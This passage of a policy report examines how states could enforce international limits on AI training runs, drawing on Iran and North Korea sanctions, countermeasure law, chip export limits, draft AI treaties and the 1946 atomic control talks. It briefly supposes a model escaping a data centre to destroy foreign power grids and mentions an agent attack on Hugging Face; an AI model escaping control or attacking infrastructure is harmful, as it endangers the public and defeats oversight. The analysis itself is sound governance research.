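Iran ignored the July order, and the Council unanimously adopted its first sanctions in December. States had to stop supplying Iran with listed nuclear and missile equipment and freeze the assets of named people and organisations. The Council also ordered Iran to give the IAEA the access it requested to verify the suspension. China's representative described the sanctions as limited and reversible, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006). Iran kept enriching uranium for years and accepted strict limits only in 2015, after the Council had added several rounds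 of sanctions and the United States and Europe had cut its oil income.

The law did not require the Council to move this slowly. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council demanded its withdrawal the same day and imposed a trade embargo four days later. With Iran, the facts were technical and many governments preferred to keep negotiating. A dispute over a secret training run would probably resemble Iran's case, because inspectors would have to explain computing records to diplomats while the host country offered an innocent explanation.

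### The end of the North Korea panel

Sanctions also need people to check whether states obey them. In 2009 the Security Council created a panel of eight experts to do this for its sanctions on North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The panel gathered and analysed information for the Council's sanctions committee, investigated smuggling, weapons sales and other breaches, and published its findings. The Council renewed the panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years, for about a year at a time.

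On 28 March 2024, thirteen Security Council members voted to renew the expert panel's mandate again, China abstained, and Russia used its veto. The Russian ambassador said that the sanctions had lost touch with reality and that the panel repeated biased Western information. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, the American representative said Russia vetoed the renewal because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Several members accused Russia of buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

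The sanctions remain in force because they have no expiry date (Associated Press, 2024). Russia could stop the monitoring by blocking one renewal, but it would need the Council's agreement to lift the sanctions. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own team to report on violations. The team can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, so governments that distrust its members can more easily dismiss its reports.

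A permanent member could get rid of AI inspectors in the same way if the Council had to renew their mandate every year.

### Snapback

The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted a way to restore sanctions that Russia and China could not veto. Iran agreed to limit its programme, and in resolution 2231 the Council agreed to end its earlier sanctions. Under the snapback clause in paragraph 11 of that resolution, if a participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the sanctions would return automatically.

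This reversed the usual effect of the veto. Normally, Russia could block new sanctions on Iran by vetoing them, but under snapback Britain could restore the old ones by vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted.

The first attempt to use snapback failed. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. It argued, in a letter that the United Nations circulated, that resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving the deal could not change this. Nearly all the other Council members disagreed, and the UN did not treat the sanctions as restored.

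France, Germany and Britain, which were still in the Iran nuclear deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes to pass, so it failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also received four votes. The UN Secretariat considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September.

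Russia, China and Iran maintain that the UN sanctions on Iran ended permanently when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Sedehi (2026) examines their objections in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. The most serious concerns procedure. The nuclear deal required a complaint to go through a joint commission, and possibly foreign ministers and an advisory board, before a participant could take it to the Security Council. The Europeans started this process in 2020, but the commission never met. They had previously used the same requirement against Iran when it reduced its compliance after the American withdrawal.

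The three governments also argued that the Europeans could not enforce a deal they had broken themselves by failing to provide the trade benefits Iran had expected. International courts have been reluctant to dismiss claims on the ground that the claimant also broke the agreement. Iran added that the Europeans had acted in bad faith, since Iran had just reached an agreement with the IAEA on inspections.

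The Europeans have the better case on the wording of paragraph 11. It requires a notice from a participant that believes another has seriously failed to perform, and does not mention the earlier steps. But the deal is annexed to the resolution, so the opposing view has some basis. No international court has settled the question.

The dispute has made the restored sanctions much harder to enforce. The committee that supervises them works by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from listing a company or even adopting an agenda. In June 2026 the Council had to vote on whether to hold a meeting about the committee. It voted 11 to 2 in favour, and the two opponents could not block the meeting because procedural decisions cannot be vetoed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed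 an American draft resolution on monitoring the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*.

A few days earlier, the IAEA had also reported Iran to the Council again. Its Board had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because of unexplained uranium traces, but did not report the finding until 9 September 2026. The Board voted 23 to 3 to report it, with eight abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The report came 454 days after the finding, one day less than it had taken to get from finding to sanctions the first time.

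For AI, the Council could approve an embargo on chips in advance and suspend it for as long as a country kept its training within agreed limits. If the country exceeded those limits, another government could restore the embargo by giving notice. The drafters would need to say who could give notice, whether talks had to come first, and whether a government that had left the agreement could still do so. They should also require the monitoring team to return when the embargo is restored. The clause could apply to the United States or China, but only if both voted for it at the start.

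### Suspending a treaty's benefits

Governments can respond to a breach without asking the Council, starting by taking away the benefits the treaty gives the violator. In April 2021, for example, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's vote in the OPCW after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Losing a vote does a government little harm. Parties to an AI treaty could impose a stronger penalty if membership gave access to something valuable, such as shared computing power or advanced chips.

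Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties can also suspend the treaty after a material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If they all agree, they can suspend it for the offender or for everyone. A single party can suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A secret training run far above the limit might do this, because each country holds back its developers on the understanding that the others do too.

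This remedy would often make the danger worse. If China broke the limit, the United States could lawfully lift it for its own developers, and both countries would then be training dangerous models. The threat might still deter a country that was ahead, and wanted to stay ahead, from breaking the limit first.

### Countermeasures

A state can also take countermeasures, acts that would normally be illegal but are lawful in response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001, and courts treat many of them as customary law. Before acting, a state must normally ask the offender to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end when the offender complies. It should also be reversible as far as possible.

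In 1978, for example, French authorities stopped Pan Am from flying passengers to Paris on a smaller aircraft after a change of planes in London. The United States responded by ordering Air France to stop some of its flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators held that the American measure did not seem clearly out of proportion, even though it was considerably more severe than the French one.

Suppose a country had promised in a trade agreement to supply another with chips, and the buyer then broke an AI treaty that both had joined. The supplier could suspend deliveries as a countermeasure until the buyer stopped the training run and admitted inspectors. The same breach might entitle every party to respond, for the reason given under Article 60. The Commission deliberately left open whether a country that is not affected in this way may take countermeasures on behalf of the others.

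No state can take countermeasures against a non-party merely for training above the treaty's limit, because the non-party has not breached any obligation. Other governments can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as withdrawing an ambassador or refusing to sell chips that no agreement obliges them to sell.

### Trade limits and chips

From 1990, the Montreal Protocol required its parties to ban imports of the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 it required them to ban exports to non-parties too. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it followed the protocol's rules. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars that used these chemicals, joined in 1992, probably in part because of the trade limits.

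An AI treaty could treat advanced chips the same way. Its parties would sell them only to countries that had joined or could prove their data centres kept to the limits. They would also need to stop their companies from renting computing power to developers elsewhere, or a developer could train its model abroad without buying any chips.

World trade law generally forbids export bans, but one exception lets governments take measures they consider necessary for their essential security in wartime or "other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each government decides for itself when this exception applies. In a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held in 2019 that judges can review whether such an emergency exists. China brought a WTO challenge to American limits on chip exports in December 2022. A separate exception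 covers measures that carry out a state's duties under the UN Charter for peace and security, so an embargo ordered by the Security Council would be much easier to defend legally.

Chip limits take effect slowly because a ban can prevent a country from building its next data centre but won't stop chips it has already installed from working.

### Force against a data centre

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. A missile attack on a data centre in another country would clearly violate it, unless the Security Council had authorised the attack, the host country had consented, or the attacker was acting in self-defence. A state's breach of an AI treaty would not by itself give other states the right to attack it.

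Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think a state may also act just before an attack, and they often cite the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An ordinary training run would fall far short of this standard, because the finished model might never harm anyone and there would be time to try other responses.

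In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Israel and the United States also claimed self-defence for their attacks on Iran in June 2025. Many international lawyers rejected the claim because there was no public evidence that Iran was about to attack with a nuclear weapon.

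Those attacks began one day after the IAEA Board's finding of non-compliance. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that Iran's envoy later called the timing proof of a hidden agenda. It adds that the 2026 war also started a day after an IAEA report on activity near the bombed sites. The timing does not prove that the finding or the report caused an attack, but a government might refuse to admit AI inspectors if it feared that its enemies would use an unfavorable report to justify a strike.

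Self-defence would be easier to argue if a model had escaped from the data centre and was destroying power grids abroad, but lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike the territory of a host that did not direct the attack. A cyber operation that physically destroyed the chips would probably count as force too. One that only paused the run might not. If the host had broken its treaty duties, another party might justify pausing the run as a countermeasure, though the law here is unsettled. Either kind of operation could easily damage hospitals or businesses that used the same data centre.

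### A training run of 29 days

Imagine a country that has joined an AI treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP on any unlicensed run. One of its companies has 100,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, and uses 40% of that speed. It reaches the limit after

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

If the treaty's board found a breach on the first day of the training run and every later step took as long as it did for Iran, the company would reach 10^26 FLOP 104 days before the board reported the case to the Security Council. The same chips could complete ten runs of this size by the time the Council ordered the country to stop, and fifteen by the time of the first sanctions.

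A much faster process, taking about 16 days, is possible. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection can end about nine days after the request, excluding travel, and the inspectors must give a preliminary report within three days of their return. The Security Council could then impose sanctions in four days, as it did against Iraq in 1990. This would work only if another country requested the inspection by day 13 of the run, no permanent member used its veto, and the host obeyed the Council.

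The treaty could instead require the host to pause the run as soon as the board received a credible complaint, while inspectors investigated. The International Seabed Authority's emergency orders are a partial precedent. A false complaint could be expensive, since leaving 100,000 chips idle for 16 days would cost about $77 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The treaty could require a country that complained in bad faith to pay compensation.

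Sanctions imposed after the training run can still punish the country and deter others. They can also limit how widely a developer uses the model, because serving many users takes a lot of chips. But they cannot reliably undo the breach. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and could no longer use it. A country that handed over a model, however, could secretly keep a copy.

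### What other states could lawfully do

In this case, the lawful responses depend on both the legal basis of the limit and the host's position:

| Legal basis of the limit | Host is a party to the AI treaty | Host is a non-party | Host is a permanent Council member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | The body can use the powers in the treaty, such as a stop order or loss of benefits. Injured parties can take countermeasures. | The limit does not apply. Parties can refuse to sell chips, within trade law. | The same as for other parties or non-parties, depending on whether it has joined. It can veto any referral for Council sanctions. |
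| Resolution of the General Assembly | The body can publish findings and recommend measures. It can enter only with the host's consent. | The same. | The same. The host cannot veto the resolution. |
| Chapter VII decision | The Council can order a halt, inspections or an embargo, and can authorise force. | The same, because UN members are bound without joining the AI treaty. | The Council has the same legal powers, but the host can veto their use. |

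A permanent member's veto does not protect it from responses outside the Security Council. If the United States joined an AI treaty and broke it, other parties could suspend benefits or take countermeasures without a Council vote. They might not do so, because many of them depend on the United States for chips, software and military protection.

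## What the draft AI treaties would authorise

Researchers outside government have drafted treaties that would limit training runs, but none of them binds any state. The drafts range from a ban that each country would enforce alone to a system in which Chinese officials could refuse permission for a training run in Texas.

### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains an early full treaty text. Andrea Miotti then worked at the AI company Conjecture. Under the treaty, states would ban any AI system, civilian or military, that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop. Developers could build systems that took between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP if they showed that they followed safeguards such as security rules and outside audits.

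The ban covers possession and use as well as training. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 38 times the permitted amount of compute, so each party would have to stop people from keeping copies of it. The definition of FLOP counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with shorter numbers, so a company could argue that a very large run fell under the limit.

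The treaty would commit its parties to negotiate in good faith to create an international body, but would not create one itself. Until they succeeded, each party would enforce the ban at home, report its own large stocks of chips, and tell the UN Security Council about suspected violations. Each would also have to test an emergency plan for halting a run that crossed the limit.

The treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification. If only Iceland and Malta ratified it, it would be in force without affecting any frontier developer. The parties would meet every year in Geneva to review the limit, but the text has no voting rule for changing it.

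### A pause ordered by AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose giving an international network of these institutes the power to pause development. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, auditors would examine any model above a compute threshold, along with the developer's security and management. Development above the threshold would stay legal unless the network found the risks unacceptable, whereas Miotti's treaty would ban all development above its upper limit.

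The network would need grounds for a pause, and current tests may not supply them. Scholefield and colleagues report the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes might still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests stronger evidence, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, but such a trial could easily take longer than the training run.

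Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, as companies in other dangerous industries must. They accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions, so the proof would have to rest on broader risk assessments. When the evidence is unclear, the run would stop under their approach, whereas it would continue if the institutes had to prove danger.

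A network would also depend on its members' access to models. Other researchers cited in the review expect that an institute may only be able to run the most sensitive tests on models from its own country, and that other institutes would have to accept the results. The American institute would then be the main judge of American models. Certifying countries instead of companies has the same weakness. The review found no official Chinese institute in early 2025, but it lists five Chinese organisations that did similar work between them. Each institute would need national legislation before it could order a company to stop.

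### The agreement drafted at MIRI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, is the most detailed text. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's researchers think it would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while companies continued to run existing models.

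The agreement prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens, so the approval rule would cover quite small models. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Many of those models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and people around the world have copies that states could not get back. The separate limit would let states stop anyone from making large changes to those copies.

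Before a monitored run, the developer would report its code, data and planned FLOP to an international Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model. If it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour, it could order a pause until it considered the run safe.

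The agreement also covers hardware. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly by calculating how long an unmonitored group would take to reach the thresholds. Using half its maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them reach 10^22 FLOP after

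10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or about 7.3 days.

Sixteen unmonitored chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes training a forbidden new model with them impractical. But they would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, enough to break the limit on modifying an existing model.

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty, in force after two ratifications | Agreement led by the United States and China, with no article on ratification or entry into force |
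| Thresholds | Safeguards above 10^21 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 (10^23 for further training of existing models) |
| Deciding body | Yearly conference with no voting rule | Council of two, which must agree |
| Licence or pause | Each state regulates and halts runs itself | Both countries' inspectors approve runs, and the technical body can order a pause |
| Inspection | States report their own chips and negotiate access for outside investigators | Continuous monitoring on site, plus challenge inspections if the council agrees |
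| Sanctions | Reports to the Security Council | More monitoring, surrender of chips, economic sanctions, "Protective Actions" that can include force |
| Non-parties | No special rules | Normally no AI chips; "Protective Actions" also possible |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice and removal or disabling of chips |

### Two governments with a veto

The agreement's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It could act only if both agreed, and each could veto decisions of the technical body. This arrangement can stop a training run before it starts, because either country's inspectors can refuse approval, but it works badly once the run is under way. If the technical body ordered a pause in an American run, the United States could veto the order, and China could no longer stop the run by withholding approval.

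Challenge inspections have a similar flaw, because both council members would have to agree to each one. The United States could therefore block a search of a secret data centre in Nevada. Once both members agreed, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on that convention, but it does not let the host block one. Their agreement partly makes up for this veto by having the United States and China gather their own intelligence to check compliance.

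A different version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the same thresholds but has no such vetoes. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. A standing agency would run the system under a council of fifteen, made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten members elected by the parties. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, so if all fifteen voted, eight could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over that country's objection. A monitored run could begin if the agency did not respond to the developer's report within 30 days, but the agency could extend its review repeatedly.

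This version acknowledges that it was written without much expertise in international law, and says that some governments might refuse to give an international organisation so much authority. The council of two is more realistic in this respect because neither the United States nor China risks being outvoted, but this also means that neither can be forced to accept an inspection or a pause.

The council of two would disadvantage other countries. They could join the agreement but would have no vote on the thresholds, and the council could amend the agreement without their consent, which even the Montreal Protocol does not allow. The technical body would also pass all the information it received, such as a French company's training code, to the United States and China. Another article states that parties will not gain access to one another's models, so the drafters would have to reconcile the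 two provisions. Scher and colleagues reply that the council could expand, and that a small one can change the rules faster.

### Non-parties and withdrawal

Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need the technical body's permission to buy other chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including the processors in ordinary phones and computers. This would put far more pressure on governments to join than a ban on AI chips alone, but much of the burden would fall on people and businesses with no connection to frontier AI.

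Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips but few governments recognise it as a state. It already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips, with Taiwan declaring that it considers itself bound by the agreement's principles.

A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and use that time to remove or disable its monitored chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no clear precedent for this. The duty would be binding during the notice period, but a government could breach it by refusing to dismantle anything, and would still have the chips. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's data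 centres, but the withdrawal article does not require them.

### Permission to use force

The agreement lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a country that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined. These can include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. A party should normally try sanctions and other peaceful steps first, and it must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop.

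The agreement presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. A party could therefore claim permission to bomb a data centre over a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1. That claim would be weak in law, because the UN Charter's limits on force take priority over any other treaty, and a country that never joined the agreement has not consented to being attacked.

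Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran. Those cases show what governments are willing to do, but not that the law allowed it. They also cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives the power to authorise force to the Security Council, not to individual states. Their better argument is the practical one that governments might attack anyway if they felt threatened enough, and that written conditions could make mistakes and abuse less likely. But the Executive Council would review each attack, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

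### Which powers have a precedent

Most of Miotti's treaty resembles existing arms control agreements, in which states have often promised to ban something at home, report what they have and negotiate further measures later. Its withdrawal clause closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's but doubles the notice period to six months.

The limits and monitoring in the MIRI agreement also have precedents. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a numerical limit much like a FLOP threshold. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed on limits that required them to scrap existing ships, just as this agreement sets its threshold below the compute used to train models that already exist. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and governments have long coordinated export controls on sensitive equipment.

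Requiring permission to train an AI model would be a newer kind of treaty power. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain factories for thirteen years and scan large vehicles leaving them, but they could not go inside. None of the treaties that Scher and colleagues cite lets one country's inspectors refuse a civilian project in another. The International Seabed Authority comes closer, but it governs only seabed that no country owns.

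The institutes' power to order a pause would also go beyond the European Commission's present powers, which mainly concern models on the European market.

### Dependence on the United States and China

Scher and colleagues consider the United States and China both essential to their plan. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two stopped together but nobody else did, developers elsewhere might need a couple of years to catch up. The drawbacks they list include losing the American lead in AI, forgoing useful products, and risking leaks through inspections.

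MIRI accepts that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. Its *Summary*, published in May 2026, argues that many policies looked impossible until shortly before governments adopted them, and that a crisis or a near miss could prompt rapid action. The Hugging Face break-in came two months later, but the United States still rejected international control in September. One incident without deaths does not fully test MIRI's argument, but it suggests that a near miss would have to be considerably worse to have that effect.

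MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps. The two countries' 2026 arrangement on AI incidents fits the early part of this plan. The arrangement is much easier to accept than the later steps because neither government has to let the other's inspectors into a data centre.

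### Thresholds that lose force

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Any threshold would become less effective as algorithms improved, and so would the hardware limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so after two years 16 chips could do what now takes 144.

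A single invention can also suddenly reduce the computation needed. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it ineffective. They based their thresholds on 2025 algorithms, and they worry about methods that improve a model by letting it compute for longer on each question. If companies had already trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also need to control its use, which would be more intrusive and might not be possible. The agreement lets companies keep running existing models, so a limit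 on training would not by itself prevent existing agents from carrying out an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that could make the thresholds less effective. An international office would decide which work governments must monitor and which they must ban. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. For banned subjects, governments would have to prohibit teaching, funding and publishing as well as the research itself.

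They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend them by arguing that capability depends on both computation and algorithms, so progress would continue if governments limited only one. If it continued for long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and states would have to monitor those instead. This argument is strong for a halt that lasts decades but weaker for a temporary limit, because states could lower the threshold a few times before they had to consider home computers.

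Research rules would affect individual scientists, unlike hardware rules, which mostly affect companies and institutions with expensive equipment. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They concede that a government could abuse this monitoring, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of one company would concentrate power far more. That argument will persuade only readers who think a company might soon build superintelligence.

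The precedents for these restrictions come mainly from national law and voluntary agreements among scientists. In the United States, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows this. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A law against publishing a better training method would probably face the same constitutional challenge, and its boundary would be vaguer. The agreement restricts work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and experts could easily disagree about whether a particular paper did so.

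Enforcement would also be harder than for hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with commonly available computers might be able to develop a different approach to AI.

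## The 1946 dispute over international control of atomic energy

Governments negotiated for more than three years over an international body with powers much like those in the draft AI treaties. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an authority that would control the world's uranium, run every plant capable of making bomb material, and license most other uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. The talks failed, and states later gave the IAEA only some of the powers in the American plan.

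### The UN Atomic Energy Commission

The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a UN commission on atomic energy in November 1945, and the Soviet Union agreed to one in December. On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly created the commission through its first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*. Of the 51 members, 47 voted in favour, none voted against, and four did not vote.

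The commission had twelve members, the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada. The Assembly asked it for "specific proposals" on four subjects:

- sharing basic science between all countries;
- limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses;
- removing atomic bombs and other weapons of mass destruction from national arsenals; and
- protecting states that complied from others that cheated, by inspection and other means.

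The UN Atomic Energy Commission could not order a government to close a plant, admit an inspector or hand over uranium. It sent its reports to the Security Council, which could also give it directions on security matters, and the General Assembly told it not to infringe on the responsibilities of any other UN organ. The commission made every decision by a majority of its members under its rules of procedure, according to its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), so the Soviet Union had no veto there. But the majority could only approve a recommendation, which the Soviet Union could block in the Council, and any system of control would then need a treaty ratified by states.

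### Why the American experts rejected inspection alone

Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

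The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. After several weeks, they agreed unanimously that inspection could not give enough security if countries kept their own uranium mines and plants.

Their argument began with the technology. A country needs uranium to make reactor fuel or a bomb. It can separate out uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, or use a reactor to turn some uranium into plutonium. Much of this work is the same for peaceful and military purposes. If governments promised not to make bombs but kept the plants, their rivals would have to trust them not to use the plants for weapons later. A government that feared a rival was cheating would also have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

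Inspectors were supposed to remove that fear, but Barnard and colleagues doubted they could. No single check was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. One uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as measuring instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues expected foreign inspectors with special privileges to annoy Americans as much as anyone else.

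It would also be hard to recruit good inspectors, because the job was mostly police work. An agency that only inspected would not do research or build anything, so even good inspectors would soon fall behind the engineers they were checking. They could hardly search for new types of factory that they did not know existed.

### An authority that would run the dangerous plants

Barnard and colleagues concluded that countries should give up the legal right to do dangerous atomic work themselves. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits. It would also run the plants that made plutonium and separated uranium-235, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Because its staff would design and operate reactors, the Authority could attract capable people who would recognise new ways to cheat.

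This monopoly would make violations much easier to prove. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to find out where the ore was going. Under the monopoly, any mine not run by the Authority would itself be a violation. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light", and other governments could respond to it without waiting for evidence of a bomb.

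The monopoly would cover any activity that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. Governments and companies could do everything else, including using radioactive material in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually building power stations.

Reactors that the Authority did not run would use "denatured" fuel, which contained other material to make it unsuitable for a bomb. The Authority would own this fuel and lease it to users. A country that wanted a reactor would submit the design, get a licence and accept visits from the Authority's researchers, who would also act as inspectors. The consultants expected the Authority to deal with governments, not private companies. They estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one large power reactor might need two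 or three years to turn it into a few bombs.

The denatured fuel had to come from the Authority's own plants, which would produce about as much power as the licensed reactors, so the Authority would own roughly half of any large atomic power industry. This was an ambitious role for an organisation that did not exist yet. The consultants left hard questions open, such as how to compensate the mines' owners and where to put the plants.

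Denaturing also proved less reliable than the consultants hoped. They had warned that new methods might change the situation, and in 1977 the American government disclosed that in 1962 it had successfully tested a bomb made with plutonium from power-reactor fuel. Their principle of constantly reviewing the line between safe and dangerous work has therefore held up better than the line they drew.

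They thought the Authority could be a subsidiary agency of the UN but would need "a convention or charter" to define its powers. A resolution like the one that created the commission would not have been enough.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on early warning rather than a list of punishments, so that other countries could act, alone or together, before a violator had a bomb. Its proposed Atomic Development Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world to keep a strategic balance, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants too.

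Under the plan, the United States would share its knowledge gradually. Acheson's committee thought the information needed just for the negotiations could save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. Once the plan was fully working, the United States would lose nearly all its advantages in atomic energy, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The committee left the American government to decide when to stop making bombs.

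### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. Baruch presented it at the commission's first meeting on 14 June 1946, in the speech now called *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work and its licensing of other work, but was less definite about ownership of the mines. He also warned that the public had overestimated denaturing.

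His most important addition was punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

1. having or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. having or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally;
3. seizing property that belonged to the Authority or that it had licensed;
4. deliberately interfering with its work; and
5. running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

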